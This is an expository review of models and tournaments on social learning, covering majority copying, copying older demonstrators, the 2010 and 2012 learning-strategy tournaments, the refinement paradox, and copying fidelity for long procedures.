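McElreath and colleagues first considered a world divided into many places, each with its own right behaviour that never changes. Some adults move but keep doing what was right where they came from, and young people can't tell them from the natives. A young person who copies one adult at random therefore risks copying an immigrant. Copying the majority usually avoids this mistake, if most adults there behave in the right way for that place.

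The same arithmetic applies to a newcomer who is willing to learn. In a maize-growing village where 80% of households treat the grain with lime, a newcomer who copies one household has an 80% chance of picking up the treatment, and one who follows the majority of three has about a 90% chance. The newcomer doesn't need to have heard of pellagra, or to wait and see who falls ill, so majority copying can work for a causally opaque procedure in a way that testing can't.

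If few people move and individual learning reduces payoffs a lot, but not too much, majority copiers can drive out individual learners altogether. The average payoff then rises above β − κ, the level it stays at while individual learners remain. McElreath and colleagues think these conditions are rare. They also analysed learners who compare two people and copy the one who seems to be doing better. These learners always did better than random copiers in the divided world, as long as apparent success was at all related to the behaviour.

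### When the majority is out of date

When the right behaviour instead changes over time, and everywhere at once, there are no well-adapted natives to copy. Everyone who learned before the change has the same outdated behaviour, so the majority favours it. Individual learners find the new behaviour, but majority copiers ignore it while it is rare.

The illustrative table below, calculated from McElreath and colleagues' formulas, shows the share of the population that is correct after such a change. It assumes that the share of individual learners stays fixed and that they always succeed.

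| Generations of learning since the change | 20% learn individually, the rest copy at random | 20% learn individually, the rest copy the majority | 10% learn individually, the rest copy at random | 10% learn individually, the rest copy the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| 4 | 59% | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| 6 | 74% | 62% | 47% | 16% |
| 8 | 83% | 87% | 57% | 16% |

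When 20% of the population are individual learners, majority copying delays the recovery at first, then speeds it up once more than half of the population is right. When only 10% are individual learners, the recovery stalls with about 17% of the population right, and the old behaviour could persist indefinitely. In an evolving population, individual learners would then multiply because they would be doing far better than everyone else.

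In McElreath and colleagues' simulations, majority copiers took over when conditions differed only between places and did poorly when conditions changed only over time. When both happened, each at a rate of 5% per generation, their success fell between these two results. They declined after every change, but between changes they were less likely than random copiers to copy immigrants.

Earlier modellers disagreed about majority copying. Henrich and Boyd found in 1998 that evolution favours it under a wide range of conditions. Wakano and Aoki found otherwise in 2007, and suspected that the earlier simulations hadn't run for long enough. McElreath and colleagues point out that Henrich and Boyd's modelled environment varied across both space and time, while Wakano and Aoki's varied only over time. This difference explains the disagreement, and it means a model must specify how the environment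 varies to settle whether following the majority is beneficial.

Change over time also favours learners who hedge by choosing at random between copying and learning individually. Reproductive success multiplies across generations, so one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. McElreath and colleagues found that hedgers replace a mix of pure copiers and pure individual learners when the environment changes over time, but have no clear advantage when it differs only from place to place.

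### Learning from the old or the young

A learner may also be able to see how old a demonstrator is. Older people learned longer ago, so what they learned may be out of date if the world has changed. But they have also survived, which is a good sign if the behaviour affects survival.

In *When does selection favor learning from the old*, Deffner and McElreath (2022) added age groups to Rogers' model. In most of their analysis, individuals learn only when young. Age groups didn't resolve Rogers' paradox, since the average payoff still depended only on what individual learners earn. But people with the wrong behaviour die sooner, so the right behaviour becomes more common among the survivors.

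In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking much, older groups are better adapted than younger ones if

p < 1 − u/(1 − σ).

Here p is the chance that a young person acquires the right behaviour, u is the chance per time step that the world changes, and σ is the survival rate of people with the wrong behaviour divided by that of people with the right one. Suppose 93% of people with the right behaviour survive each step and 85% of the others do. If the world has a 1% chance of changing each step, the old are better adapted as long as fewer than about 88% of the young acquire the right behaviour. With a 5% chance of change, that limit drops to about 42%, and with a 10% chance the old are never better adapted.

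A preference for copying the old was still slow to appear in Deffner and McElreath's simulations. It is favoured when the world is stable and the behaviour matters greatly for survival, but almost everyone is already right under those conditions, so it hardly matters whom one copies. The preference evolved widely only when copying failed 30% of the time, which left more of the young with the wrong behaviour. When the world changed often, but not so often that copying disappeared, a preference for copying the young evolved instead, because only they were likely to have learned since the last change.

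Deffner and McElreath note that their model leaves out another possible reason to copy older people. Some skills take years of practice, so an old cook may be better than a young one.

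## The 2010 tournament of learning strategies

The models so far compare a handful of strategies, all picked by the modeller. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) instead offered €10,000 for the best learning strategy anyone could write, and let the entries compete in a simulation. They took the idea from Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which strategies of cooperation competed. They received 104 entries, most from academics. Three came from high school students, and one of those finished tenth.

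### A hundred options that keep changing

Each simulation contains 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs are small and a few are large. In each round, every payoff has a fixed chance of being replaced by a new random one. This kind of problem is called a restless bandit because it resembles a slot machine, or one-armed bandit, with many arms whose payoffs keep changing. Working out the best strategy mathematically is extremely hard and perhaps impossible, so the organisers could be confident that no entrant would look up the answer.

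An agent is born knowing nothing and makes one move per round:

- **Innovate** is individual learning. The agent learns one behaviour it didn't know, picked at random, and exactly what it pays.
- **Observe** is copying. The agent sees a behaviour that another agent is using in that round, and roughly what it pays.
- **Exploit** means using a behaviour the agent already knows. No other move earns anything.

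The tournament has no equivalent of κ, the extra penalty for individual learning in Rogers' model. Both kinds of learning take one round, but Observe is less reliable. Sometimes the agent picks up a random behaviour instead of the one it saw, and wrongly expects it to yield the demonstrator's payoff. The payoff it sees also contains random error. Observing a behaviour the agent already knows wastes the round, which is the main reason 53% of Observe moves in the first stage of the tournament added nothing new.

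Each agent has a 1 in 50 chance of dying in any round, so it lives for 50 rounds on average. When an agent dies, a newborn replaces it, and agents that have earned more per round of life are more likely to be the parent. The newborn usually inherits its parent's strategy.

In the first stage, every entry met every other entry in 20 simulations of about 10,000 rounds each. Each entry invaded a population of its rival in ten of them and defended against invasion in the other ten. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 rounds. Each payoff had a 1% chance of changing per round. This is fairly slow, since a behaviour keeps its payoff for about two lifetimes on average.

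The best ten entries went on to a second stage, where they all competed at once. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) reports that the organisers ran 14,000 simulations covering 280 combinations of the rate of change, the size and frequency of copying errors, and the number of demonstrators an agent sees at once. They ran another 1,000 with random settings, weighted towards slow change, and got the same ranking.

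### What separated high from low scorers

First-stage scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. A statistical model with five features of the strategies accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores. Two features had by far the largest effects. Strategies scored higher if more of their learning was copying, and lower if their agents varied a lot in how long they learned before first using a behaviour, because some agents then waited far too long to start earning. Learning too often also lowered a strategy's score.

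The better strategies timed their learning well. When the population's average payoff fell, the ten finalists responded with a burst of learning within three rounds. Entries near the bottom of the ranking responded much more weakly.

Copying strategies may have succeeded because the people who wrote them were better at designing strategies in general. To test whether copying itself mattered, Rendell and colleagues rewrote the winner, discountmachine, to use Innovate wherever it had used Observe. The rewritten version came last among the finalists. Against the original alone, it couldn't establish itself until every payoff had a 50% chance of changing in each round. Strategies that copied heavily also did well when copying errors were large, and even when copying gave no useful information about payoffs.

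### How discountmachine decided

Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, both of Queen's University in Ontario, wrote discountmachine. *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament* (Fogarty, Rendell and Laland, 2012) and the original tournament paper explain its rules.

**It copies whenever it learns.** The one exception is the founding generation of a simulation, when there may be nobody to copy.

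The strategy estimates how fast payoffs change by counting how often the payoff of a behaviour it knows has changed, then dividing by the number of rounds it has known that behaviour. One change in 20 rounds gives an estimate of 5% per round.

**It marks down old information.** If a behaviour paid w when the agent last learned its payoff, i rounds ago, discountmachine expects it to pay

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ),

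where p is the estimated chance of change and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. The chance that nothing has changed in i rounds is (1 − p)ⁱ, and in that case the behaviour still pays w. If its payoff has changed, the best guess is the average. Suppose a behaviour paid 10 ten rounds ago, the average is 2 and p is 5%. There is a 60% chance that it still pays 10, so its expected payoff is 6.8. A behaviour that the agent has just seen paying 8 is a better choice.

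It discounts information copied from others more heavily when its estimate of p is higher, meaning that the environment is more changeable.

The strategy discountmachine learns only when it expects a higher total future payoff from learning first than from using the best behaviour it already knows, giving less weight to later payoffs. No other finalist did this. As a result, discountmachine spread its learning more evenly over an agent's life than the others did.

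The runner-up, intergeneration, used the same formula for old information. Some other entries discounted at a fixed rate. One, SpyNWork, which came 34th, ignored anything it hadn't updated in the last 25 rounds. Fogarty and colleagues point out that this is like assuming a 4% chance of change. The real chance in the first stage was 1%, so a payoff 25 rounds old was still correct 78% of the time, and SpyNWork was discarding mostly good information. But a crude rule can work well. The entry dynamicAspirationLevel marked down every behaviour by a set amount each round and came third in that stage.

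Fogarty and colleagues also sorted the entries by how they used memory. Entries that used the past to predict future change, or discounted old information, had the highest median score. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that such foresight may help explain why humans copy so well. The evidence for this is thin. Heyes (2016), in *Blackboxing*, objects that they sorted the entries informally and after the fact, and cited no evidence that people use memory this way while animals don't. In the statistical model of first-stage scores, estimating the rate of change had a slight negative effect, too small to distinguish from zero. However, that model included the amount and spacing of learning as separate factors, and estimating the rate of change may help mainly by improving those.

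### Filtering by demonstrators

Rendell and colleagues attribute the success of copying to filtering by the agents being copied. Agents normally use the best behaviour they know, so copiers rarely see the bad ones. Innovate draws from all the behaviours an agent doesn't know, good and bad, while Observe draws from those that other agents have already chosen over alternatives. When the organisers changed the simulation so that copiers couldn't benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly.

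A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how strong the filter is. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so innovating yields 0.5 on average. The best of n random options averages n/(n + 1), so copying a demonstrator who uses the best of two known options yields 0.67 on average, and copying one who uses the best of three yields 0.75. The tournament's payoffs favour copying even more, because a few are very large. There, the best of three random behaviours averages about 1.8 times the average payoff of one, compared with 1.5 times in the example.

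The filter also helps explain how copying could win when more than half of the attempts added nothing. An agent with a behaviour worth 0.6 gains 0.08 on average from innovating, because a random option is better 40% of the time, by an average of 0.2. Copying the best of three options would gain it 0.18 on average. If 53% of copying attempts teach it nothing, regardless of the quality of the behaviour being copied, the average gain is still a little over 0.08.

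Now let the information age. If each payoff has a 10% chance per round of being redrawn, a payoff is unchanged after five rounds with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it has changed, the new one averages 0.5. Information five rounds old is therefore still worth

0.75 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41 ≈ 0.65.

After 20 rounds it is worth 0.53. However old it gets, it is never worth less than the 0.5 that innovating yields.

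In Rogers' model, by contrast, an outdated copy is worth nothing on average, which is less than the β − κ that individual learners earn. If outdated copies are worth nothing in the example too, information five rounds old is worth only 0.75 × 0.59, or 0.44, and innovating is better than using any copy more than three rounds old. The filter and the rate of change are unchanged, so the different result comes entirely from the value of an outdated copy.

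Conversely, suppose an outdated copy in Rogers' model earned β − κ, just as an individual learner does. Copiers would then earn at least as much as individual learners, and more whenever their information was fresh, so they would take over the whole population. Once they had, nobody would have fresh information and the average payoff would return to β − κ. The value of an outdated copy therefore explains much of why copying dominated the tournament when Rogers expected a mix of copiers and individual learners, but it doesn't determine whether copying makes the population better off.

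Which assumption is more realistic depends on the behaviour. An outdated tip about where to pick berries may lead someone to an average patch, as in the bandit, but outdated advice about which water is safe may leave them much worse off than if they had checked. Payoffs in the tournament are never negative, so no behaviour can do harm.

The filter also works only for payoffs that demonstrators can see. Agents in the tournament learn a behaviour's payoff as soon as they use it. A cook who tries three ways of softening maize can choose the best for taste and effort, but probably learns nothing about which of them prevents pellagra.

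### Where new behaviour comes from

The finalists that placed higher in the tournament tended to have lower average payoffs when the organisers gave each one a population to itself. Rendell and colleagues call the effect of the heavy copiers parasitic, because they benefit from discoveries that other strategies make. Copying wasn't always bad for the group, though. When all ten finalists competed together, average payoff had a weak positive correlation with the share of learning that was copying (0.16), but among weak entries the correlation was strongly negative (−0.71).

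Copying errors affect these results because an agent that miscopies picks up a random behaviour, which can bring new behaviour into a population even if nobody innovates. When the organisers removed these errors, strategies that only copied could no longer keep average payoffs high on their own. Discountmachine and intergeneration still took the first two places against other finalists, some of which innovated.

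The organisers concluded that strategies mixing both kinds of learning can be invaded by pure copiers. Castro and Toro (2012), in *Imitation or innovation?*, found that a mixed strategy could instead invade a population of pure copiers and become the majority. They used the tournament's conditions but made the strategies unselective, so that they differed only in how much of their learning was copying. After the invasion, average payoff settled above that of a population of individual learners, which is a way out of Rogers' paradox. The result doesn't show that an unselective mix would beat discountmachine, which owed much of its success to choosing when to copy.

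A tournament can also rank only the strategies that people enter. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game* (Carr, Raboin and colleagues, 2012) avoids this limit by deriving a formula for a strategy's expected reproductive success in the same game. It also gives algorithms for computing strategies close to the best possible reply and mixes of strategies close to an equilibrium.

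Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, exactly solved a simpler restless bandit with one good option and infinitely many bad ones. An agent that doesn't know the good option copies with some probability and otherwise searches alone. In the only equilibrium, every agent has the same probability of copying, which is always below 1. Agents in this equilibrium do better than individual learners if copying succeeds often enough compared with searching, and larger groups need a smaller margin.

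One of their examples has ten agents, and the good option changes on 2% of turns. Searching succeeds 30% of the time, and copying succeeds 80% of the time if any agent knows the good option. The figures below follow from their formulas.

| How agents learn | Share of learning attempts that are copying | Time an agent knows the good option |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches alone | 0% | 60% |
| Equilibrium | 71% | 64% |
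| Best for the group | 48% | 67% |

So copying makes this group better off, but each agent copies more than is good for the others. Nakayama and colleagues regard their equilibrium as a solution to Rogers' paradox, though their model makes copying very safe. When the good option changes, everyone who knew it immediately forgets it, so nobody can copy outdated information, as agents could in Rogers' model, where this was the problem. Copying is also just as likely to succeed when one agent knows the good option as when nine do.

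*A note on the evolution of social learning* (2025) also relies on mixed strategies, arguing that copying benefits the group as long as individuals can use them and don't pair up at random.

### Is Innovate a fair picture of individual learning?

Innovate gives an agent a behaviour at random, whereas a person working something out would usually have some idea of what to try. Fogarty and colleagues accept that real learners may not choose at random, but say the assumption kept the game simple and attractive to entrants.

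All 100 payoffs are also independent, so knowing one behaviour's payoff doesn't help an agent predict another's. *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task* reports an experiment in which participants searched a grid of 165 options where neighbouring options had similar payoffs, so anyone who noticed the pattern could search systematically. In the example with payoffs between 0 and 1, an innovator who used such a pattern to rule out the worse half of the options would average 0.75, as much as someone copying the best of three. Agents in the 2010 tournament also cannot improve a behaviour they already know, although agents in a later tournament, described in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, could.

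Heyes's more basic objection is that Innovate is unlike any form of individual learning she knows of, because an agent learns a behaviour's exact payoff without having to use it. Psychologists would call Exploit trial-and-error learning, because the agent acts, sees the result and updates what it knows, but the tournament didn't count it as learning. When Heyes replotted the scores with Exploit counted as individual learning, the link between copying and success disappeared. She asks for a new tournament with more realistic assumptions, and doesn't conclude that individual learning is better.

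Heyes's new plot is hard to interpret. It shows copying as a share of all moves, so a strategy that spends too much time learning appears as a heavy copier, and such strategies scored badly however they learned. The plot also doesn't account for the poor result of the version of discountmachine that couldn't copy. But Heyes is right about Exploit, because agents test a copied behaviour every time they use it and can drop it when its payoff falls, somewhat as critical social learners do. The tournament therefore shows that copying is a better source of behaviours to try than random sampling, but it gives much less evidence about whether learners can do without experience of their own.

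### What a copying population knows and does

Copying might make a population less varied, since everyone could end up doing the same thing. In the 2011 follow-up, Rendell and colleagues reran the ten finalists and recorded separately what agents knew and what they did. They measured the amount of knowledge as the number of behaviours that at least one agent knew, and the amount of behaviour as the number that at least one agent was using. Evenness measured how equally a population spread itself over the options, from 0 if everyone had the same single behaviour to 1 if all behaviours were equally common. Persistence was how long a behaviour stayed known, or in use, without a break.

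| | Knowledge, as copying increases | Behaviour, as copying increases |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | rises until agents between them know nearly all 100 | falls |
| Evenness | no clear change | falls sharply |
| Persistence | sometimes rises to hundreds of generations | falls |

Most of these changes came when copying passed about 70% of all learning. Beyond that point, most agents in some populations were using the same one or two behaviours, although the agents together knew nearly every behaviour.

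Copying preserves knowledge because a behaviour that several agents have copied survives the death of any one of them. Newborns also help keep poor behaviours in circulation, since they know very little and have to use whatever behaviours they have in view of others. Meanwhile, agents with good strategies soon stop using a behaviour once its payoff drops, so the behaviours in use change quickly.

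Rendell and colleagues think this store of unused knowledge helped copiers cope with change. Unlike a copier in Rogers' model, an agent in the tournament can switch to another behaviour it knows when payoffs change. Faster change made populations use more behaviours, and use them more evenly, but did not affect what they knew.

The researchers describe the follow-up as correlational because they didn't set the amount of copying directly. But they did test two assumptions by running each finalist alone. Without copying errors, populations knew and used fewer behaviours and kept using the same ones for longer, up to seven times as long for some strategies. Without useful information about payoffs, populations knew and used more behaviours because agents couldn't be as selective.

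In further simulations with 10,000 possible behaviours and a single strategy, more copying could still increase the amount of knowledge, but only up to a point. When agents learned only by copying and never made a mistake, knowledge fell to almost nothing.

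## The tournament in which behaviours could be improved

A second tournament, modelled on the one in 2010, let agents improve behaviours as well as learn them. Entries closed in February 2012, and Elena Miu, Luke Rendell and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*. They wanted to explain why many animals copy one another but only humans clearly have cumulative culture, in which knowledge builds up over generations and produces technology that nobody could have invented alone.

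The 51 entries competed for €25,000. Each population again had 100 agents choosing among 100 behaviours, but the agents now had a fourth move, Refine, which took a round and improved a behaviour they already knew.

### How improvement works

An agent that improves a behaviour learns its new payoff exactly, but not how many improvements the behaviour already has. An agent that copies a behaviour also gets all its improvements, whereas one that innovates always gets an unimproved version. When the environment changes, a behaviour gets a new basic payoff, but its improvements keep their full value.

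Each improvement adds 95% as much as the one before. If m is the average payoff of an unimproved behaviour and R is the most improvements a simulation allows, then r improvements add

50m(1 − 0.95ʳ) / (1 − 0.95ᴿ).

With R at 100, the first improvement adds about 2.5m, the tenth 1.6m and the fiftieth only 0.2m. About ten improvements are enough to make an ordinary behaviour better than the best unimproved one.

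The organisers also changed the rules so that an agent learns nothing when copying fails. In 2010, the agent acquired a random behaviour instead.

The first stage tested three additions to the game separately: improving behaviours, choosing whom to copy, and migrating between three populations with different payoffs. For each addition, every entry was tested to see whether it could invade a population of each other entry. The ten best entries for each addition then competed together under a wider range of conditions. The third stage combined all three additions and pitted the five best entries from each of those contests against one another.

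### Little learning, mostly by copying

First-stage scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.86. A statistical model of the scores in the version with improvement gave these estimates:

| Feature of an entry | Estimated effect on score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves spent learning or improving | −0.798 | 0.078 |
| Share of learning that is copying | +0.379 | 0.077 |
| Whether it ever improves a behaviour | −0.057 | 0.035 |

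The first two effects are clear. Good entries spent as little time as possible on anything other than exploiting, and when they learned, they mostly copied. The third estimate is small and less than two standard errors from zero, so it is weak evidence that improving lowers an entry's score. In *Understanding Human Culture*, her doctoral thesis on the same simulations, Miu (2017) found that entries that never improved anything scored slightly higher on average than the rest, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

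Populations nevertheless improved their behaviours a great deal. In 60% of the simulations that allowed improvement, at least one behaviour reached the maximum level, and in more than 80% the payoffs rose above the best available without improvement.

As improvements accumulated, populations came to use far fewer behaviours. Miu found that first-stage populations used only three or four at a time, although their members knew about 40 between them. Populations made up of the ten best entries soon settled on one or two. In the 2010 tournament, heavy copying had also reduced the range of behaviours agents used, but between them they still knew nearly all 100.

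Part of that contrast may come from the new rule for failed copies, since random mistakes used to bring in new behaviours. But the versions of the second tournament without improvement had the same rule, and their populations stayed more varied. An agent that knows a highly improved behaviour has little use for alternatives, because a change in that behaviour's basic payoff is unlikely to make another one better. Populations also stayed more varied when the limit on improvement was low. Agents could then finish improving a behaviour within a lifetime, so they depended less on what earlier generations had done.

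### Everyone gains, but the improver pays

Miu and colleagues call their main result the refinement paradox. Everyone is better off in a population with a long history of improvement, but improving a behaviour doesn't generally benefit the individual who does it. Economists would call an improvement a public good, because one agent's use of it doesn't leave less for others and nobody can stop others from copying it.

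An agent that improves a behaviour misses a round of exploiting. Agents born later have to spend a round learning something anyway, so they can copy the improved version without giving up an extra round. The improver keeps its higher payoff but loses its advantage over them, and reproduction depends on doing better than others.

The table below, calculated from the tournament's payoff formula, shows how long that advantage must last to make up for one missed round. It assumes a behaviour with a basic payoff of 5m and a limit of 100 improvements.

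| Improvements already made | Payoff now | Gain from one more | Rounds needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5m | 2.5m | 2 |
| 10 | 25m | 1.5m | 17 |
| 20 | 37m | 0.9m | 41 |
| 30 | 45m | 0.5m | 82 |
| 50 | 51m | 0.2m | 266 |

Each improvement to a behaviour makes the next one less worthwhile, because the gain is smaller and the agent gives up a more valuable round to make it. An agent can expect to live about 50 more rounds, whatever its age, so after about 23 improvements another one isn't worth making, even if nobody ever copies it.

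Many simulations reached the limit of 100 improvements partly because improvements never wore off. A simulation ran for up to 10,000 rounds, so a population could reach the limit if one agent improved the best version every 100 rounds and another agent copied the result. Agents also couldn't see how many improvements a behaviour contained. Miu points out that they could only find out whether another improvement was worthwhile by making it, and several entries improved behaviours more than they needed to.

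A simpler model shows why increasing a discovery's value to everyone may not encourage people to innovate. Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *From information free-riding to information sharing*, compare people who innovate and share the result with people who never innovate. Innovating costs the innovator c and gives everyone a benefit b, and the innovator also gets a private reward x for sharing. Since both types receive b, innovators do better only if x is greater than c, however large b is.

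Mesoudi and colleagues also consider innovators who can keep their discoveries secret at a loss of d. If secrecy always works, sharing does better only when x is greater than b − d. If x is 0.2 and d is 0.05, secrecy does better once b exceeds 0.25. Advances in knowledge can therefore undermine the sharing that produced them, because they make each new discovery more worth hiding.

Agents in the tournament couldn't hide anything, and their private reward was the head start they had before others copied them. Unlike x, that reward grows with the size of the improvement, which is why improving could be worthwhile early on. Human societies have other ways to reward innovators. In further models, Mesoudi and colleagues found that sharing can spread if it mainly helps relatives, if people choose partners who share, or if groups that share outcompete groups that don't.

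### How the winner used improvement

Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, who had won in 2010 with discountmachine, won again with an entry called farsightpolymorph. It improved behaviours only under restricted conditions and stopped when it estimated that the behaviours in use around it were already highly improved. From then on it did little more than copy a behaviour and exploit it.

This timing fits the table above. In a population that has not yet improved its behaviours, an agent that makes an improvement can recover the payoff it lost by doing so within a few rounds, before many others have copied the improvement. Later, an agent that makes an improvement does not recover that payoff, and the benefit goes to agents not yet born.

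The entries in second to fourth place also used Refine selectively. Another successful entry, modes, improved behaviours only when an agent was old. Reproduction depended on average payoff per round of life, so a round without a payoff lowered an old agent's average less than a young one's.

Miu found that entries that used Refine scored much better in simulations that reached full improvement than in those that didn't, while other entries did about equally well in both. This doesn't show that being among improved behaviours raised the scores of entries that used Refine, because the entries themselves determined how much improvement took place. An entry that used Refine had time to improve behaviours fully if it took over the population, but left them unimproved if it lost quickly.

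### Selective improvers against a blind copier

To separate these effects, Miu and colleagues ran another contest. They pitted six of the best flexible entries, all of which could decide when to improve a behaviour, against a simple strategy. This strategy observes once, then exploits what it saw for the rest of its life without checking for a better behaviour. The researchers stopped each simulation when the behaviours in use reached a chosen average level of improvement, then compared the two sides' average lifetime payoffs.

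The selective improvers did better at low levels of improvement, and the blind copier did better at high levels.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two agents each live for 50 rounds and spend the first copying the same behaviour, which has a basic payoff of 5m. One exploits it for the remaining 49 rounds. The other spends nine rounds improving it and exploits it for 40, so it needs a payoff about 22% higher per round to match the first agent's total. Nine improvements make the payoff of an unimproved behaviour nearly five times as large, but add less than 3% if the behaviour already has 50 improvements. The two agents' totals are equal when the behaviour they copy has about 17 improvements.

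Blind copying is also less risky when nearly everyone uses a highly improved behaviour, because it hardly matters whom an agent copies. In a population where most behaviours are poor, an agent that copies once and never looks again may be stuck with a bad one for life.

Miu and colleagues left farsightpolymorph out of this contest because it was a strong improver that otherwise behaved much like the blind copier, so it fitted neither side. The blind copier therefore beat six good entries without facing farsightpolymorph. The best policy in the tournament was to improve early and copy blindly later, which requires some way of telling when to switch.

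Miu and colleagues suggest that people have made blind copying worthwhile by filling their world with highly improved technology. They think this may help explain over-imitation, the human habit of copying even steps that are plainly unnecessary. The connection is loose, because behaviours in the tournament have no steps. The blind copier is blind in the sense that it doesn't look for alternatives, and it could still understand how its one behaviour works. The tournament therefore gives a reason to stop looking for alternatives, but it doesn't compare copying actions with copying goals.

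### When improvements can fail

Every attempt to improve a behaviour in the tournament succeeds, and the agent immediately sees by how much, but real attempts often fail. If only one in ten worked, the first improvement in the table would take about 20 rounds, instead of two, to make up for what the agent gave up to attempt it. Fewer agents would then try, and fewer populations would reach the level where blind copying wins. In populations that did reach it, the case for blind copying would be even stronger, because further attempts would be less rewarding. These are inferences from the payoff formula, since the tournament didn't include failed improvements.

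Changes that look like improvements but do harm would have a different effect. If a cook left the lime out of the maize recipe to save work, blind copying would spread her version, because the harm is slow to show. A newcomer would do better to copy the old recipe, or to compare the health of households that use each version. This too is a prediction, but *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* provides related evidence. It reports that copying the behaviour with the highest payoff brings populations closer to the best solution when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but that progress is slower when they are noisy or delayed.

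### When the world changes

The blind copier probably benefits most from the assumption that improvements survive environmental change. A behaviour with a basic payoff of 5m and 100 improvements is worth 55m, and it still earns 50m if its basic payoff falls to zero. Miu found that faster change led entries to improve their behaviours more, because improvement protected them from change.

Some improvements do last in this way. A sharper blade is useful whatever people are cutting. But other improvements depend on the environment, so years of refinements to a fishing net are of little use if the fish disappear.

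Suppose instead that a change wiped out all of a behaviour's improvements. At the three rates of change used in the first stage, an agent that copied once and never looked again would have about a 5% chance of losing its improvements before it died at 0.1% per round, about 33% at 1% and about 85% at 10%. Blind copying might still do well at the slowest rate. At the other two, agents would need to notice the loss and learn again, and it would help if some agents had retained alternatives. No stage of the tournament tested this, but *Pathways to cultural adaptation* similarly predicts that changing environments favour broad repertoires as a hedge.

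The same assumption bears on why human societies are so much more varied than the simulated populations. Miu and colleagues suggest that differences between places, together with migration, help preserve variety. Their version with migration kept populations more varied, but it didn't allow behaviours to be improved. In the third stage, which had both migration and improvement, Miu found that variety collapsed almost at once. Migrants in that stage kept the full value of their improvements, so moving hardly reduced the value of their best behaviour. If improvements worked only where people had developed them, migrants would have more to learn and different places would be more likely to keep different behaviours.

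### When people can combine behaviours

Agents in the tournament couldn't take a part from one behaviour and add it to another. If they could, the 40 or so rarely used behaviours could supply parts for new ones, and a population that let them disappear would lose the inventions those parts could have made possible.

*Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) simulated this kind of learning. Agents chose one of ten options at each of ten steps, and earned less for choices that fitted badly with earlier ones. In easy tasks, the steps barely affected one another, and it made little difference whether agents improved an inherited solution or combined parts of several. In hard tasks, where a good solution depended on the whole combination, populations did best when their members were highly intelligent but rarely innovated,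 mostly recombining what others already knew.

This supports half of the tournament's conclusion, namely that even capable learners should do little original work when a task is hard and others have already made progress on it. But recombination favours copying from several people, because an agent that copies one behaviour and then stops looking has nothing to combine it with. Miu and Morgan compared how well whole populations performed, so their comparison doesn't show whether a blind copier could invade a population of recombiners. A strategy that is good for the population can still lose to one that lets others do the combining.

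Programming contests run by the software company MathWorks come closer to real life. Participants posted code for a difficult problem, and everyone could see its score and reuse it. They could combine pieces of code, and their changes could make a program worse. Miu analysed 19 of these contests, with an average of 120 participants each. Solutions still became more alike as people copied and adjusted the current best entry, with occasional jumps to a new idea. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* notes that this can look like following the majority even though participants were following the best score.

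So the loss of variety doesn't depend on improvements always working or on a ban on combining behaviours. The contests provide weaker support for blind copying. Participants could see which entry was best and chose it deliberately, and Miu found that the more successful participants explored more. They were also competing for first place, which nobody can win with an exact copy of the leading entry. An agent in the tournament could do well with an exact copy because it only needed a high average payoff.

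## Long procedures: accuracy, errors and invention

In the second tournament, an agent needed only one round to copy a behaviour, whether it had a hundred improvements or none. But a person who copies a long procedure has many chances to make a mistake. If a recipe has 20 steps and a learner copies each step correctly with probability 0.95, the probability of copying the whole recipe correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At 0.99 per step, it is 0.82.

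Whether the recipe lasts also depends on how many people try to learn it. Suppose two people try to learn it from each person who knows it, and a learner who gets any step wrong has nothing worth passing on. At an accuracy of 0.95 per step, each person who knows the recipe leaves 0.72 successors on average, so it dies out. At 0.99, each leaves 1.64, so it spreads. With two learners per person, a procedure lasts only if learners get all of it right more than half the time, which limits it to 13 steps at 0.95 and 68 at 0.99.

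### Why one teacher is not enough

In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) derived the general rule behind this calculation. A cultural parent is anyone from whom a learner tries to pick up a trait. Suppose each learner has one cultural parent, chosen at random, and learning succeeds with probability p, which is below 1. If a share x of one generation has the trait, only px of the next will have it, so the share shrinks every generation. Repeated practice with the same parent slows the decline but can't stop it, because a learner whose parent lacks the trait has no chance to learn it.

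A learner who tries n cultural parents in turn picks up the trait with probability

1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

Suppose a fraction x of the population has a trait, and each learner has n cultural parents and acquires the trait with probability p from each parent who has it. The share of the next generation with the trait is then 1 − (1 − px)^n. While the trait is rare, this share is close to npx, so the trait can last if np is greater than 1. With two parents, p has to be above one half. For the 20-step recipe, p is the probability of copying all 20 steps correctly. If learners copy each step with probability 0.99, p is about 0.82, and about 95% of people eventually know the recipe. If they copy each step with probability 0.95, p is about 0.36, and a recipe that everyone knows at first is known by about 2% of the population after ten generations.

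Adding cultural parents helps less than improving accuracy. If learners have n cultural parents and copy each step with accuracy a, the longest procedure that lasts has just under ln n / (−ln a) steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, while doubling it by adding parents requires squaring their number.

| Cultural parents per learner | Longest lasting procedure at 0.95 per step | At 0.99 per step |
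|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 13 steps | 68 steps |
| 4 | 27 steps | 137 steps |
| 16 | 54 steps | 275 steps |

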